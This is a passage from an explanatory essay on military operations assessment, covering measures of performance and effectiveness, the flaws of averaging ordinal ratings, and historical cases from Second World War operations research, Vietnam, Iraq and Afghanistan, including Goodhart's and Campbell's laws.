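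Feedback can determine whether an action has its intended effect, and it is easy to get wrong. Suppose an insurgency has 1,000 members and soldiers capture 100 a month. Planners who ignored feedback would expect to capture every member in ten months. But if anger at the raids brings in 0.8 recruits for each capture, the movement still has 760 members after a year, and if it brings in 1.2, the movement grows to 1,240. Planners who included feedback in their model would know that they needed to find the number of recruits per capture, but they could not get that number from the model.

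The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pursued this approach in the later 2000s with COMPOEX, short for Conflict Modeling, Planning and Outcomes Experimentation. The programme linked models of a country's PMESII systems. Planners entered a schedule of military and civilian actions, and the software projected how conditions in the country might develop. Linking models brings back the problem of long chains, because an error in the economic model becomes an input to the political one. Modellers can test such a system on a past conflict, but if it has many adjustable coefficients, it may reproduce that one conflict for the wrong reasons.

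Better simulation would also leave a gap that Major William Young of the US Air Force identified in a student paper, *Understanding and Diagnosing Adversary System Behavior in 4th Generation Warfare*. He observed that most Western militaries were investing heavily in tools that connect actions to effects, but few people had examined how effects connect to the end state. In his hypothetical case, two countries dispute some islands, and American planners decide that the occupying country should open talks with the other. If they succeed, the occupying country's leader may look weak at home, which could destabilise his government and the region. Young thought planners would have to use debate, with computers as an aid, to work out how effects connect to the end state, because people must agree on what the problem is before they can compute a solution.

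### Why the numbers went unchecked

A weather forecaster who gives a 0.8 chance of rain makes such forecasts often enough to learn whether it rains on about 80 per cent of those days. An analyst of foreign leaders would need a similar supply of cases. Even ten would not be enough, because if he says 0.8 and the true probability is 0.6, he will still see eight or more successes about one time in six. In practice he may have one war against one president. He may never see what the president would have done if nobody had bombed the junction, although the net requires a probability for that case too.

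The intermediate steps are even harder to verify because many nodes in an influence net are beliefs, which nobody can observe directly. Wagenhals and Levis used the nets for beliefs and decisions because engineering models already existed for physical systems. This division was reasonable, but it meant relying on experts' unverified numbers where evidence was scarcest.

Davis noted that nobody may ever know precisely why Milosevic gave in to NATO in 1999. The bombing was becoming more effective, a ground invasion looked possible, his political position at home was worsening, and he may have been exhausted. An analyst who had assigned a probability to any one of those causes could not have checked the estimate even after the war ended. Davis also doubted that people are consistent enough for a single number to describe them. During the Cuban missile crisis, the reasoning of President Kennedy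 and his advisers shifted from day to day with tiredness, the order of events and the vividness of particular facts.

Dick, drawing on a 2005 survey of effects-based software by Thomas Triscari and William Wales for the Air Force, reported that predictive tools were the most common kind and that they relied on people to estimate probabilities, which people do badly. The George Mason team nevertheless kept using its nets. *Computational Modeling of Cultural Dimensions in Adversary Organizations* (Levis, 2010) includes applications to East Timor and to a crisis between India and Pakistan. Elder and Levis (2017) used the nets to plan for the "gray zone" between peace and conflict, and a study by George Mason University (2021) for a military planning project still has an appendix on them. This long use suggests that planners find the diagrams helpful, but it is not evidence that the probabilities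 are accurate.

### Exploring many cases

Davis had proposed a different use for models in 2001, before most of this software existed. He thought analysts should stop trying to predict a single outcome and instead run a simple model under a wide range of assumptions. They should then report the circumstances in which a plan succeeds or fails, along with the most likely, best and worst cases. He called this exploratory analysis. He also disagreed with those who wanted to leave morale and willpower out of the models because nobody could measure them. He cited the MIT professor Jay Forrester, who had observed that ignoring a factor amounts to assuming its effect is zero, which is often absurd.

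In one of Davis's examples, long-range aircraft and missiles must stop an invading army. The usual studies assumed that the enemy would keep advancing until it suffered massive losses. Davis treated the level of losses at which the army would break as uncertain, and compared a standard campaign with one that concentrates on the front of the column. The concentrated attack was unlikely to do worse and might stop the army much sooner, so a commander could prefer it without knowing the breaking point. When Davis added a small ground force in the invader's path, the worst case became the loss of that force. A sensible commander would then have to reduce the risk first or keep the soldiers out.

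A model can help choose the better of two plans even if it is wrong about how well either will do, as long as the ranking holds across the plausible cases. *Robust action strategies to induce desired effects* (Tu, Levchuk and Pattipati, 2004) took a step in this direction by using a genetic search to find plans that hold up when the model's parameters are uncertain or something unexpected happens.

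It is less useful for deciding whether to act at all. In the five-step chain at the start of this section, suppose the planners know only that each step's probability is between 0.5 and 0.9. The chance of success is then somewhere between 0.03 and 0.59. That range reflects their uncertainty better than 0.33 does, but a president deciding whether to start a war would learn little from it. He also cannot treat the share of model runs in which a plan succeeds as its probability of success, because the analysts chose which cases to run. If they test a hundred variations on a timid enemy and ten on a stubborn one, a plan that works only against the timid enemy will still succeed in most runs.

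Exploration also requires small models, as Davis said. Testing three values for each of eight uncertain inputs takes 6,561 runs, but with 40 inputs it would take about 10¹⁹, so analysts have to sample the cases or leave inputs out. They can vary only the inputs they have thought to include. In the fuel example, varying railway capacity would not have revealed the farm lorries that the transport officer commandeered.

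Davis expected even the best analysis to leave substantial uncertainties, and wanted commanders to monitor events and plan from the outset to adapt. Commanders can adapt in time only if they can tell from the indicators which of the many cases they are in.

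## Measures of performance and measures of effectiveness

Early in the Second World War, enemy aircraft were badly damaging British merchant ships in the Mediterranean, so the British began to give some ships anti-aircraft guns and crews. The programme was expensive, and the guns were needed in many other places. People argued about it for nearly a year. A single gun with a half-trained crew had little chance of hitting an aircraft, and the records showed that gunners had shot down the attacker in only about 4 per cent of attacks, which hardly seemed to justify installing the guns.

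According to Morse and Kimball's *Methods of operations research* (1951), the analysts then changed their minds because the guns were there to protect the ship, and a gunner who spoils a pilot's aim has helped the ship even if the aircraft survives. They compared attacks in which a ship fired its gun with attacks in which it had no gun or did not use it. In the records of both low-level and dive-bombing attacks, gunfire made the bombing considerably less accurate and gave the ship a better chance of escaping. Morse and Kimball concluded that the guns more than paid for themselves if they cut the chance of sinking by more than half.

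The comparison may make the guns look better than they were. Some ships probably held their fire because the attacker surprised them, and a surprised ship is easier to hit whether or not it carries a gun. Analysts could have checked for this by looking only at ships that had seen the attacker coming. Refining the 4 per cent figure would not have helped, because it measured something the ships did not need.

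In today's terms, the share of attackers shot down is closer to a measure of performance (MOP), since it shows how well the gunners shot, while the share of ships sunk is a measure of effectiveness (MOE). This classification depends on the purpose of the guns. If the aim had been to wear down the enemy's air force, aircraft shot down would have been a sensible MOE, and the ships saved would have been a secondary benefit.

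Anti-torpedo nets, which merchant ships hung out on booms, saved some ships but were not worth their cost. A net could stop about 85 per cent of German electric torpedoes and 20 per cent of the air-propelled kind. About 60 per cent of the torpedoes that U-boats carried were electric, so a net would stop 59 per cent (0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 20) of those that reached it. It covered only three-quarters of the ship, which reduced the protection to 44 per cent. The Allies fitted nets to about 600 ships, and U-boats torpedoed 25 of them. Twelve did not have their nets out at the time. Among the ten that certainly did, the nets saved the equivalent of three or four ships and cargoes. An MOE would have shown this benefit, but fitting nets to the whole group had cost about twice what those ships and cargoes were worth.

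### How the definitions changed

The US armed forces now define both measures as kinds of indicator. An MOP gauges how well a unit carries out an action. An MOE measures change in the current state of a system by comparing several observations over time. ALSSA takes both definitions from the Defense Department's dictionary, which takes them from Joint Publication 5-0, the main manual on joint planning. Staffs used different definitions before the July 2017 edition.

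*Effective Operational Assessment* (Michael, 2010) pointed out that the December 2006 edition had said a measure should be relevant to the commander's decisions, measurable against a standard, responsive enough to pick up changes in time to act on them, and resourced with people and equipment to collect it. Michael, a naval officer writing at the Naval War College, complained that the manuals contained little about the process of assessment. McCormick (2010), an Army major who taught at the Command and General Staff College, found MOEs hard to understand, as did his students. When he asked around the college, the only useful source he got was a NATO manual on assessing command and control systems, which was too technical for most staff officers.

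The Joint Staff J-7 tried to fill the gap with its *Commander's Handbook for Assessment Planning and Execution* (2011). The handbook was not approved doctrine, but it shows how staffs understood the terms before 2017. An MOE then measured whether the force had reached an end state, achieved an objective or created an effect. Below each MOE were indicators, the items of information staffs used to judge it. For example, one of the handbook's MOEs is the level of public satisfaction with the electricity supply, and household survey results would have been an indicator for it.

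The 2017 wording dropped the end state, objective and effect from the definition of an MOE. It also made MOEs and MOPs types of indicator, which removed a layer from the old sequence of effect, measure and indicator. ALSSA reports that the assessment community thought this simpler. In February 2020, ALSSA removed the detailed discussion of the two measures from its own manual because both were types of indicator. It restored a discussion in Appendix B of the April 2026 edition but kept the 2017 definitions. Several passages in the appendix closely follow the 2011 handbook.

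The current definition of an MOE is too broad. Read literally, it includes the number of craters in the enemy airfield's runway, which is an MOP. The crater count indicates change in the state of a system, and the staff finds it by comparing observations over time, in this case photographs taken every morning. The older definition would have required the staff to name the effect or objective that the count measured, and they might then have noticed the mistake.

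Without an objective, a staff also cannot tell whether a rise in a measure is good or bad. One of the MOEs in Appendix B is the monthly number of tips to a telephone hotline. A rise is encouraging if the objective is to win the public's cooperation, but if the objective is to clear insurgents out of a district, success may make the number fall because people have nothing left to report.

The new wording has some advantages. It requires at least two observations to compare, so a single survey no longer qualifies as an MOE. Assessors can also track an unplanned change, such as families leaving the port, without first linking it to an objective. Elsewhere in the appendix, ALSSA advises that measures are only effective when staffs link them to tasks and effects, and directly back to the military objective. But a hurried staff can ignore that advice and still produce measures that satisfy the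 definition.

The definition does not quite fit the merchant-ship case, because the analysts compared ships that fired with ships that did not, rather than changes over time. A comparison of losses before and after the guns arrived could have hidden their benefit if the number or skill of the attackers had changed.

ALSSA points out that an MOE may fail to change because the task was the wrong one, the unit did it badly, or the enemy countered it. MOPs help to narrow down the cause. In the last year of the Pacific war, American ships nearly always detected approaching suicide bombers more than 75 miles away and sent fighters to meet them, but too often the fighters did not find them. Experts checked the height-finding radars aboard several ships. Morse and Kimball recount that a number of the readings were wrong by more than 1,000 feet, because antennas were out of alignment or operators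 lacked training. The failed interceptions had shown that something was wrong, but the fleet learned what to fix from the height error, which is an MOP. Analysts and officers then designed a three-hour calibration test that every ship could run.

### Building a measure

A staff starts with the effect and derives the MOE from it. According to Joint Staff J-7, an effect statement should link directly to an objective, be measurable, not specify how the force will achieve the effect, and be distinguishable from the objective. "Enemy aircraft can no longer support the ground attack" meets these criteria, but "Bombs have closed the runway" does not because it specifies the means.

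The staff then needs a baseline, a record of conditions before the operation begins. In ALSSA's example, a unit has to secure the borders of a country that proxy forces have been attacking for two years, and the data from those two years are the baseline. At the airfield, suppose the enemy's 40 attack flights a day are an average, and the daily number varies from 25 to 50 with the weather. If the enemy flies 28 on the day after the first raid, the staff has learned almost nothing about the raid's effect, because 28 is within the normal range.

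A measure based on only a few events can show a false trend for months. In an example from Morse and Kimball, aircraft hunting submarines flew 2,600, 3,500 and 4,000 hours in three successive months and made 5, 6 and 6 contacts. The hours flown per contact rose from 520 to 583 to 667, which looks like a steady decline in results. But if the true rate had stayed at its average of one contact in about 595 hours, the expected numbers of contacts would have been 4.4, 5.9 and 6.7. Each month's actual count is within one of the expected number, so the trend could easily be due to chance.

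Next the staff sets the condition it will accept, or a desired rate of change, based on how the planners think the action works. If they close the runway, flights should fall at once. If they cut off the airfield's fuel, the tanks still hold eight days' supply, so even a successful attack will leave the count at 40 for a week before it collapses. A staff that had set a steady daily fall as its target would conclude on the fifth day that the attack had failed. It would do better to add a measure that responds sooner, such as the fuel left in the tanks.

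Joint Staff J-7 wanted staffs to set such thresholds during planning, so that the people who report on an indicator have less room for interpretation. Definitions should also be set during planning. Soldiers who count mortar attacks, for example, have to decide whether an explosion was a mortar round or a hidden bomb, and which unit should count a round that lands on the boundary between two. If they decide differently each month, the count will change even if the enemy's attacks do not.

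Many counts are meaningless until the staff converts them into rates. In one region of the Atlantic war, antisubmarine patrol aircraft found far more submarines close to shore than further out, but three-quarters of the flying was in the inner zone and less than 1 per cent in the outer zone. When analysts calculated contacts per thousand hours flown, the inner zone was only a tenth as productive as the outer. The raw count might have persuaded planners to fly even more inshore patrols, but they moved some of the flying outwards instead. Submarine crews in the outer zone soon became warier and the yield there dropped, though it remained about three times the inshore figure.

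To compare regions of different sizes with different numbers of submarines in them, Morse and Kimball used a measure called the operational sweep rate:

sweep rate = (contacts × area searched) ÷ (hours flown × submarines in the area)

The result is the number of square miles that one aircraft effectively searches in an hour. Its theoretical maximum is twice the range at which the crew can see a submarine, multiplied by the aircraft's speed. At 10 miles and 150 knots, that is about 3,000 square miles an hour. In two of the regions, crews achieved roughly a tenth of this, partly because submarines spent time under water and partly because lookouts who might fly for six months without a sighting became less alert. A staff can compare its current results with past ones to see whether it is improving, and with the theoretical maximum to see how much more it could improve.

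Even a carefully constructed measure like the sweep rate could mislead. In one region it rose suddenly between April and May, almost entirely because the submarines had begun an all-out attack, coming closer to shore and staying longer on the surface to find more ships. The rate therefore went up in a month when merchant ships were in greater danger. It was a suitable measure of how well aircraft could find submarines, but a poor proxy for the safety of shipping.

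The staff must then name a source, decide how often to collect from it and set the format of the answer. For the airfield, they might count attack flights over the front each day from radar tracks and average the counts over a week. The baseline might be 40 flights a day, and the target an average of 10 or fewer by the third week. High precision is seldom necessary. Morse and Kimball at first accepted estimates of such quantities within a factor of three, because they were looking for mistakes whose correction would improve results by a factor of three or ten.

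Michael found that American staffs in Iraq and Afghanistan collected so many numbers that they routinely spent longer on reports than on analysis. They also tended to measure whatever was easy, and to count a programme's inputs instead of its results. One official report on Iraq gave the number of trained and equipped Iraqi security forces without making clear whether they were ready for duty. Michael would have counted the forces ready for full duty, which requires someone to judge each unit against written criteria. Joint Publication 5-0 had preferred quantitative measures because they leave less room for subjective interpretation, but Michael's count would be more useful than the official one because it relies on interpretation.

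### Counting patrols to measure an air force

Appendix B gives a worked example of how a staff should arrange its measures. The objective is air superiority near a capital city by phase 4 of an operation. The effect is that enemy air forces near the capital are "degraded to less than 30%" by phase 3.2, and the task is to attack enemy airfields from the air. The two MOPs for the task are the change in the number of friendly flights against the airfields and the change in friendly surveillance tracks of enemy aircraft.

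The effect has five MOEs, which measure changes since the end of phase 2 in contacts with the enemy, the enemy's momentum in combat, pessimistic signals from one enemy to another, enemy combat patrols, and contacts with enemy forces of platoon size (a few dozen soldiers) or larger. None mentions aircraft, pilots or airfields. "Contacts" and "patrols" could include some in the air, but the example doesn't require this.

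A staff can test an MOE by imagining that the effect has occurred and asking whether the measure would change, then imagining that it has not and asking whether the measure would stay the same. These measures fail both tests. Suppose friendly bombers destroy every enemy aircraft near the capital, and the enemy's infantry, now without air support, attacks more often. Patrols and contacts rise, and air superiority seems further away. Or suppose the infantry pulls back to rest while the enemy's air force remains intact. Patrols and contacts fall, the signals may well be gloomy, and the staff reports progress towards air superiority.

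The five MOEs were probably copied from a list of samples earlier in the appendix, which they match almost word for word. That list covers operations near an unnamed city, and its next item is roadside bombs on the main supply route, so it was probably written with a ground war in mind. All five fit the current definition of an MOE, since each tracks a change in the state of something over time. ALSSA also numbers each measure to tie it to its effect and objective, but the numbering does not prevent a staff from listing a measure under an effect it does not measure.

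The effect needs repair as well, because it does not specify what the enemy should have less than 30 per cent of. It could be aircraft, flights or trained pilots. A better version would be that, by the start of phase 3.2, the enemy can fly no more than 30 per cent as many combat flights near the capital as at the end of phase 2. With invented figures, the measures might then be:

| Measure | Baseline at end of phase 2 | Wanted | Source | Frequency |
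|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy combat flights a day within 100 km of the capital | 60 | 18 or fewer by phase 3.2, for seven days running | Radar tracks | Daily |
| Enemy combat aircraft fit to fly, at bases within range of the capital | 90 | 27 or fewer by phase 3.2 | Overhead images and intercepted messages | Every three days |
| Share of friendly missions near the capital that enemy aircraft or missiles force to turn back | 20% | 2% or less by phase 4 | Crew reports, checked against radar | Weekly |

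The staff needs the count of aircraft because an enemy may stop flying to save his air force for a later battle. Flights would then fall to almost nothing while 90 aircraft sat ready in their shelters. The enemy can use dummy aircraft to fool image analysts, but dummies do not show up on radar over the capital. The share of friendly missions that turn back measures progress toward the objective, and it may stay high even after the enemy has lost his last aircraft if his missiles still keep crews away. The planners then need another effect for the missiles under the same objective.

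The MOPs could also be better. The number of flights against airfields measures how much effort the air force made, but an MOP should measure how well it carried out the task. The share of planned aiming points that the bombs hit would come closer to doing that.

### The same number at different levels of command

An air commander whose job is to keep enemy aircraft away from the front will treat the number of enemy attack flights as an MOE. The joint commander above him wants to stop the enemy's army. He gave the air commander the task of dealing with the aircraft, so for him the same number shows how well a subordinate has carried out an action, and it is an MOP. The pattern repeats all the way up:

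| Level | What it has to do | MOP | MOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber squadron | Close the runway | Share of aiming points hit | Hours the runway stays shut |
| Air commander | Keep enemy aircraft from the front | Hours the runway stays shut | Enemy attack flights a day |
| Joint commander | Halt the advance on the port | Enemy attack flights a day | Kilometres the enemy advances each day |
| Government | Restore the border | Kilometres the enemy advances each day | Territory the invader still holds |

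Whether a number is an MOP or an MOE therefore depends on who is asking and what that person is trying to achieve. This causes trouble when commanders report a number up the chain of command without changing its label. The air commander reports, correctly, that his main measure of effectiveness has improved by 75 per cent. If the joint commander takes this to mean that the campaign is 75 per cent of the way to success, he has mistaken a well-executed task for an effect on the enemy's army, which may still be advancing.

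Joint Staff J-7 similarly recommended that the commands carrying out tasks develop the MOPs, because they know those tasks best, and that the headquarters above them develop the MOEs. This is sensible for a plan with two levels, but with more levels, somebody has to check that what one headquarters calls an effect is what the next one up asked for.

Two labels are also too few for a long chain of causes. McCormick borrowed terms from the evaluation of public programmes, where inputs go into a programme, outputs come out of it, and outcomes are the changes that result. He compared MOPs to measures of output and MOEs to measures of outcome. In his example, more foot patrols should make a population more secure, and greater security should reduce violence. He assigned an MOP to the patrols, although they are an input in his scheme. For security, the output, he relied on proxies such as the number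 of people fleeing their homes.

The end of that chain is also hard to measure. McCormick cited a RAND guidebook's warnings that police figures include only reported crimes, and that a successful reconstruction project may attract attacks, so that violence rises near the places where the programme is working. He also noted that a staff which sets out to reduce violence has already assumed that less violence will strengthen the government's control. For the government, then, reducing violence is another intermediate step towards control.

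The same measurement can be evidence for both MOEs and MOPs, even within one small unit. *Making the Soldier Decisive on Future Battlefields* (National Research Council, 2013), a study of American infantry squads, gives the example of a squad whose radio calls become fewer and shorter. This could be evidence for three MOEs, including a better shared picture of the situation and more time for the mission, or for three MOPs, including a well-designed radio interface and a network that shares information well. It could also mean that the batteries are flat, which is a good reason to collect more than one indicator.

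When several headquarters or branches serve the same objective, a commander can compare them using an MOE tied to that objective. In the second half of 1942, British aircraft could escort convoys, hunt U-boats crossing the Bay of Biscay or bomb U-boat bases. Each job had its own natural measure, such as U-boats sunk or damage to the docks, but these measures had no common unit. Morse and Kimball described how analysts converted them all into merchant ships saved per hundred flights.

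The patrols in the Bay sank about half a U-boat for every hundred flights. A U-boat on patrol sank about 0.8 ships a month and lasted about ten months, so each one destroyed saved about eight ships. An estimate based on the time the Germans needed to train a new crew gives about six. The patrols also delayed U-boats enough to save roughly one more ship per hundred flights, for a total of four or five. Bombing the bases took about 1,100 flights and deprived the Germans of some 15 U-boat months, which saved about 12 ships, or about one for every hundred flights. A hundred escort flights saved about three ships when every convoy was escorted, and about 30 when only convoys under attack or threat of attack were.

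An escort that only scares a U-boat away does not sink it, so a commander who ranked the three jobs by U-boats destroyed would have given the escort no credit for those 30 ships. Morse and Kimball thought a very small force should protect threatened convoys, and a somewhat larger one could spare some aircraft for the Bay. They added that a commander had to consider more than the figures. For instance, bombers could be diverted to the U-boat bases from time to time, but they could not escort convoys.

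## Combining indicators into a judgement of progress

Analysts in the Second World War could compare convoy escorts with raids on U-boat bases because they could measure the results of both in merchant ships saved. A staff fighting an insurgency has no such common unit. It may know how many roadside bombs went off in a district last month, how many children attend school and what share of residents told a pollster that they trust the police, but nobody knows how large a rise in school attendance would offset a given rise in bombings. The commander still wants to know whether the district is improving, and his superiors want to know the same about the whole country.

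Staffs usually combine indicators by rating each one on a scale, for example from 1 for very bad to 5 for very good. They multiply each rating by a weight that reflects the indicator's importance, then average the results to get a score for the district. They average the district scores to score the province, average the province scores to score the country, and colour a map accordingly. Assessors call this a roll-up. Field Manual 5-0, the US Army's 2010 manual on the operations process, includes a framework of this kind. Drawing on five years of experience with assessments in Iraq, Afghanistan and several headquarters, Schroden (2011) complained in *Why Operations Assessments Fail* that the approaches presented at conferences tended to have the same weighted averages and red, yellow and green charts.

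### Why ratings do not average

Suppose district A scores 5 for schools, 1 for security and 1 for courts, while district B scores 3 for all of them. A's average is 2.33 and B's is 3, so B seems to be doing better. If the staff then renumber the top grade from 5 to 10, the grades stay in the same order and nothing changes in either district, but A's average rises to 4, ahead of B's.

Ratings like these are ordinal, which means that the numbers show only the order of the grades. An average requires equal steps, so that going from 1 to 2 is worth as much as going from 4 to 5. Temperatures can be averaged because every degree is the same size. A staff that averages grades from 1 to 5 assumes that the steps are equal, usually without asking whether getting gunmen out of a district is worth the same as turning a good school into a very good one.

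Downes-Martin (2011), in *Operations Assessment in Afghanistan Is Broken*, reported that many of the staffs he observed averaged ratings in this way. He had spent six weeks in the country in 2010 as assessments adviser to a Marine command. He compared the practice to adding officers' pay grades. The grades of a major (O-4) and a captain (O-3) add up to that of a brigadier general (O-7), but the two officers together are not equivalent to a brigadier general.

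An average of ratings is sometimes safe. If a staff lists each district's ratings from best to worst, and one district is at least as good as the other at every position and better at one, it will have the higher average under any numbering that keeps the grades in order. Ratings of 5, 4 and 2 have a higher average than 4, 3 and 2 however the staff number the grades. In the first example, A is better at the top of the list and worse below, so the ranking depends on the numbering. A staff could instead compare medians, or middle ratings, because renumbering cannot reverse their order. The medians are 1 for A and 3 for B, but a commander who saw only those would not learn that A has excellent schools.

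Universities routinely average students' ratings of lecturers, which does little harm when the steps between ratings are roughly equal and most ratings are close together. In a war, the district with one or two terrible ratings is often the one the commander most needs to hear about, and its average is also the most affected by which numbers are assigned to the ratings.

### Weights, roll-ups and colours

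A further problem is that whoever sets the weights can decide which district is ahead. Suppose district C rates 2 for security, 4 for government and 5 for its economy, while district D rates 4, 3 and 2. If security counts for half the score and the other two for a quarter each, both districts score 3.25. If security counts for 60 per cent and the other two for 20 per cent each, D leads by 3.4 to 3.0. With equal weights, C leads by 3.67 to 3.0. Schroden pointed out that the weights in the Army's framework were subjective and probably arbitrary. The framework also averaged numbers with different units.

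Schroden's deeper objection was that adding and averaging ratings assume each action and its effect are independent of the others. In the airfield case, the staff might give a 5 for closing the runway, a 5 for stopping the enemy's attack flights and a 1 for halting the enemy's army. The average is 3.67, which rounds to 4, or good, even though the army is entering the port. If a plan depends on every step succeeding, the lowest rating is a better guide than the average.

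Averaging district ratings across a province can hide the conditions in which most people live. Suppose a province has one city of 400,000 people, which the staff rate 1, and three rural districts of 20,000 people each, which they rate 5. The average district rating is 4, although 87 per cent of the people live in the city. The staff could instead report the share of people living in districts with each rating, which requires no averaging. They must also decide how to treat districts they cannot assess. If they leave those out, losing contact with the most dangerous district will raise the average.

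Even simple totals can mislead. The Afghan National Police had too many patrolmen and far too few officers and sergeants, but Downes-Martin saw an assessment which stated that it had filled nearly 100 per cent of its posts. The surplus had cancelled out the shortage in the total.

Scores often reach senior commanders as colours. On the maps that Downes-Martin describes, each Afghan district had one of five colours. He found that the overall colour regional headquarters assigned happened to be the midpoint of the colours for security, governance and development. Officers who briefed these assessments struggled to relate the overall colour to anything happening in the war. The scale came from a model that divided the population into five groups, from active supporters of the government to active supporters of the insurgency. The headquarters used these groups as grades and placed everybody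 in a district in one group, or sometimes across two neighbouring ones. They therefore had no way to show a district where half the people actively backed each side. One staff proposed marking such a district as neutral, although it may be close to civil war.

Trends had the same problem. The claimed margins of error for opinion polls in Afghanistan were about 3 percentage points for the country, 5 for a region and 10 for a district. Downes-Martin therefore wanted staffs to treat any district change smaller than about 20 points as unknown. The usual formula for the difference between two independent polls, √(10² + 10²), gives about 14 points, but he thought that fraud and intimidation probably made the real margins much larger than the claimed ones. Many officers ignored the margins. One display he saw had boxes for "improving", "static" and "declining" but none for "unknown". The officer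 in charge told him that the military does not like to admit it does not know, so the staff ticked a box and added a caveat. The missing box matters because a commander who believes that nothing is changing may move his troops elsewhere, when he might have sent somebody to find out if he had known that the trend was unclear.

### The Hamlet Evaluation System

The largest roll-up of this kind was the Hamlet Evaluation System, which the United States introduced in Vietnam in 1967. Each month, American district advisers assessed the hamlets in their areas on six factors, ranging from enemy military activity to health, education and economic development. Grades ran from A, for hamlets firmly on the government's side, down to E, with a separate grade, V, for hamlets under enemy control. According to Mushen and Schroden, analysts converted the results to numbers and combined them into one "overall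 pacification number" for the most senior defence officials. Officials also liked to quote the share of the population living in hamlets graded C or better, which they called relatively secure.

That share is a sounder statistic than an average of grades, because it only requires counting people. But each grade was itself an average of scores for different factors, so high scores could hide low ones. A hypothetical hamlet with scores of 1 for both military factors and 3, 4, 4 and 5 for the rest would average 3, or C. Its people would count as relatively secure even though enemy fighters could come and go freely.

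Many advisers were responsible for dozens of hamlets, could not visit them all in a month and depended on Vietnamese officials who had their own reasons to report progress. The Simulmatics Corporation, a research firm that studied the system for the US government in 1968, was broadly favourable and thought the ratings reliable enough to follow national trends. Such reliability is useful, but it means only that the ratings are consistent. Two advisers who rely on the same district chief will agree whether or not he is telling the truth. After a revision in 1970, advisers answered more factual questions and a computer worked out the grade. This made it harder for an adviser to choose the grade he wanted, but the answers still came from the same people.

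Mushen and Schroden mainly criticise the system for sending everything to the centre and losing the local knowledge that would have explained a grade. An adviser might know that a hamlet was quiet because the enemy used it to rest, but staff in Saigon would see only that it was quiet.

### Bosnia, Iraq and Afghanistan

When NATO sent peacekeeping troops to Bosnia in December 1995, it had to invent a method for judging progress because few of the standard tools of military analysis applied. Its analysts first used "normality indicators", which compared each area with a control town that the recent violence had left largely untouched. They later replaced these with measures of effectiveness, and then with a six-month review. Much of the data came from soldiers' surveys and contacts with aid organisations, and analysts scored it against carefully worded criteria.

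The control town was a good idea because it gave the analysts something outside their own scale to compare with. Without it, they could have reported that an area had gone from 2 to 3 without anybody knowing whether 3 resembled ordinary life. But a town that escaped the war may have been richer or less divided to begin with, so other towns might recover fully and still not look like it. The changes of method also made it harder for staff to compare one year's review with the previous year's indicators.

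In Iraq, American staffs plotted indicators over time, and some weighted and averaged them. From about 2007 they used coloured charts more, which left room for judgement but did not show the reader what the judgement was. The central database of incidents contained duplicates and errors, so a headquarters cell had to publish a cleaned version every week.

The International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led coalition in Afghanistan, set up an assessment group in early 2009 that relied heavily on weighted averages. The group's head said at the time, "Our metrics suck". General Stanley McChrystal took command that year, and his review of the war called for better assessment along with a new strategy. NDU Press (2017) also traces the demand for new approaches to that change of strategy. McChrystal put more weight on commanders' written judgements and tried to declassify the assessments,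 but his superiors overruled him. General David Petraeus replaced him in 2010, and the group went back to mostly quantitative measures, displayed on red-to-green scales. In 2011 General John Allen told the group to start again.

ISAF thus changed its approach with each of three commanders in little more than two years. Schroden blamed the repeated return of weighted averages on what he called the failure cycle. Because the manuals are vague, assessors are poorly trained and copy the last headquarters' charts. Commanders find the charts useless and lose interest, so nobody senior presses for better manuals. He thought that better metrics alone would not break the cycle, and recommended that the military stop doing these assessments altogether until it had fixed the other problems in the cycle, because he believed that the assessments in Afghanistan did as much harm as good.

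### Body counts and the pressure to show progress

Dishonest reporting can also distort a judgement of progress. From 1966 to 1968 the main measure of progress in Vietnam was the number of enemy dead, which was misleading partly because of how people responded to it. American commanders were looking for the "crossover point", at which the enemy would lose fighters faster than it could replace them. Suppose the enemy gains 7,000 fighters a month and American units report killing 9,000. If the reports are right, the enemy force is shrinking by 2,000 a month. But if a third of the reported dead are civilians, double counts or inventions, it is losing only 6,000 and growing by 1,000. False reports are most likely to reverse the conclusion near the crossover point, which is where the commanders hoped to be.

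Mushen and Schroden write that some units could not confirm their numbers, some included civilians, and some inflated the count to please superiors who demanded progress. They add that even an accurate count would have been a poor measure because it came from a strategy of attrition that did not suit a counterinsurgency. The counts went on misleading people for years. Kapstein, in *Military Metrics*, describes a study in which a congressional group looked at the lopsided casualties of North and South Vietnamese forces, doubted that the North could keep fighting much longer, and thought South Vietnam was close to an economic take-off. Saigon fell within nine months of the study's publication.

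Two observations from the 1970s describe what had happened. Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy in 1975, remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, argued in 1976 that the more a quantitative social indicator counts in decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was body counts, which he thought had given soldiers the new aim of having bodies to count.

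The two laws overlap, but Goodhart's can operate without any dishonesty. Suppose that shops in safe districts stay open after dark, and a commander uses the number of open shops as a proxy for safety. If he then pays shopkeepers to stay open, the number will rise and every report of it will be true, but the streets may be no safer and the number will no longer be a reliable sign of safety. Campbell's law covers this case as well as dishonest ones, such as a shopkeeper who takes the money and closes early, or a lieutenant who adds a few shops to his count. The pressure can also come from software that searches for the plan with the best score, even if no one means to cheat.

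In Afghanistan, staffs corrupted the figures partly because nobody seemed to want them. The head of planning at a civilian organisation told Downes-Martin that he made up any numbers he did not have, and that the headquarters asking for them never sent feedback. When a colonel asked troops whether they collected all the data or invented some of it, they shuffled their feet and asked whether it was a trick question. Connable (2012) compared Vietnam with Afghanistan in *Embracing the Fog of War* and found the same problem in Vietnam, where feeding the assessment process "became a military objective unto itself".

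A commander can also mislead people using only true figures. Mushen and Schroden observed that some senior commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan chose metrics to support the message they wanted to give politicians and the public. With enough metrics, a commander can nearly always find some that show progress. If a headquarters tracks 20 indicators, and each is as likely to improve as to worsen, independently of the others, the chance that at least five improve is more than 99 per cent. An essay published by History News Network makes the same point about Vietnam, where anyone could find statistics to justify their own forecast. It quotes *Time* magazine's 1970 observation that every good sign came with a less hopeful one.

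In February 2013, after questions from the Associated Press, ISAF admitted that it had wrongly reported a 7 per cent fall in Taliban attacks during 2012. The number had hardly changed. ISAF said that staff had failed to enter some reports from Afghan forces into the database, and in March it stopped publishing the figures. Nobody showed that the mistake was deliberate. But Afghan forces were taking over more of the fighting, so each missing report made the handover look more successful. Staff would probably have checked the database sooner if it had mistakenly shown a 7 per cent rise.

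### Whether a large war can be judged without aggregation

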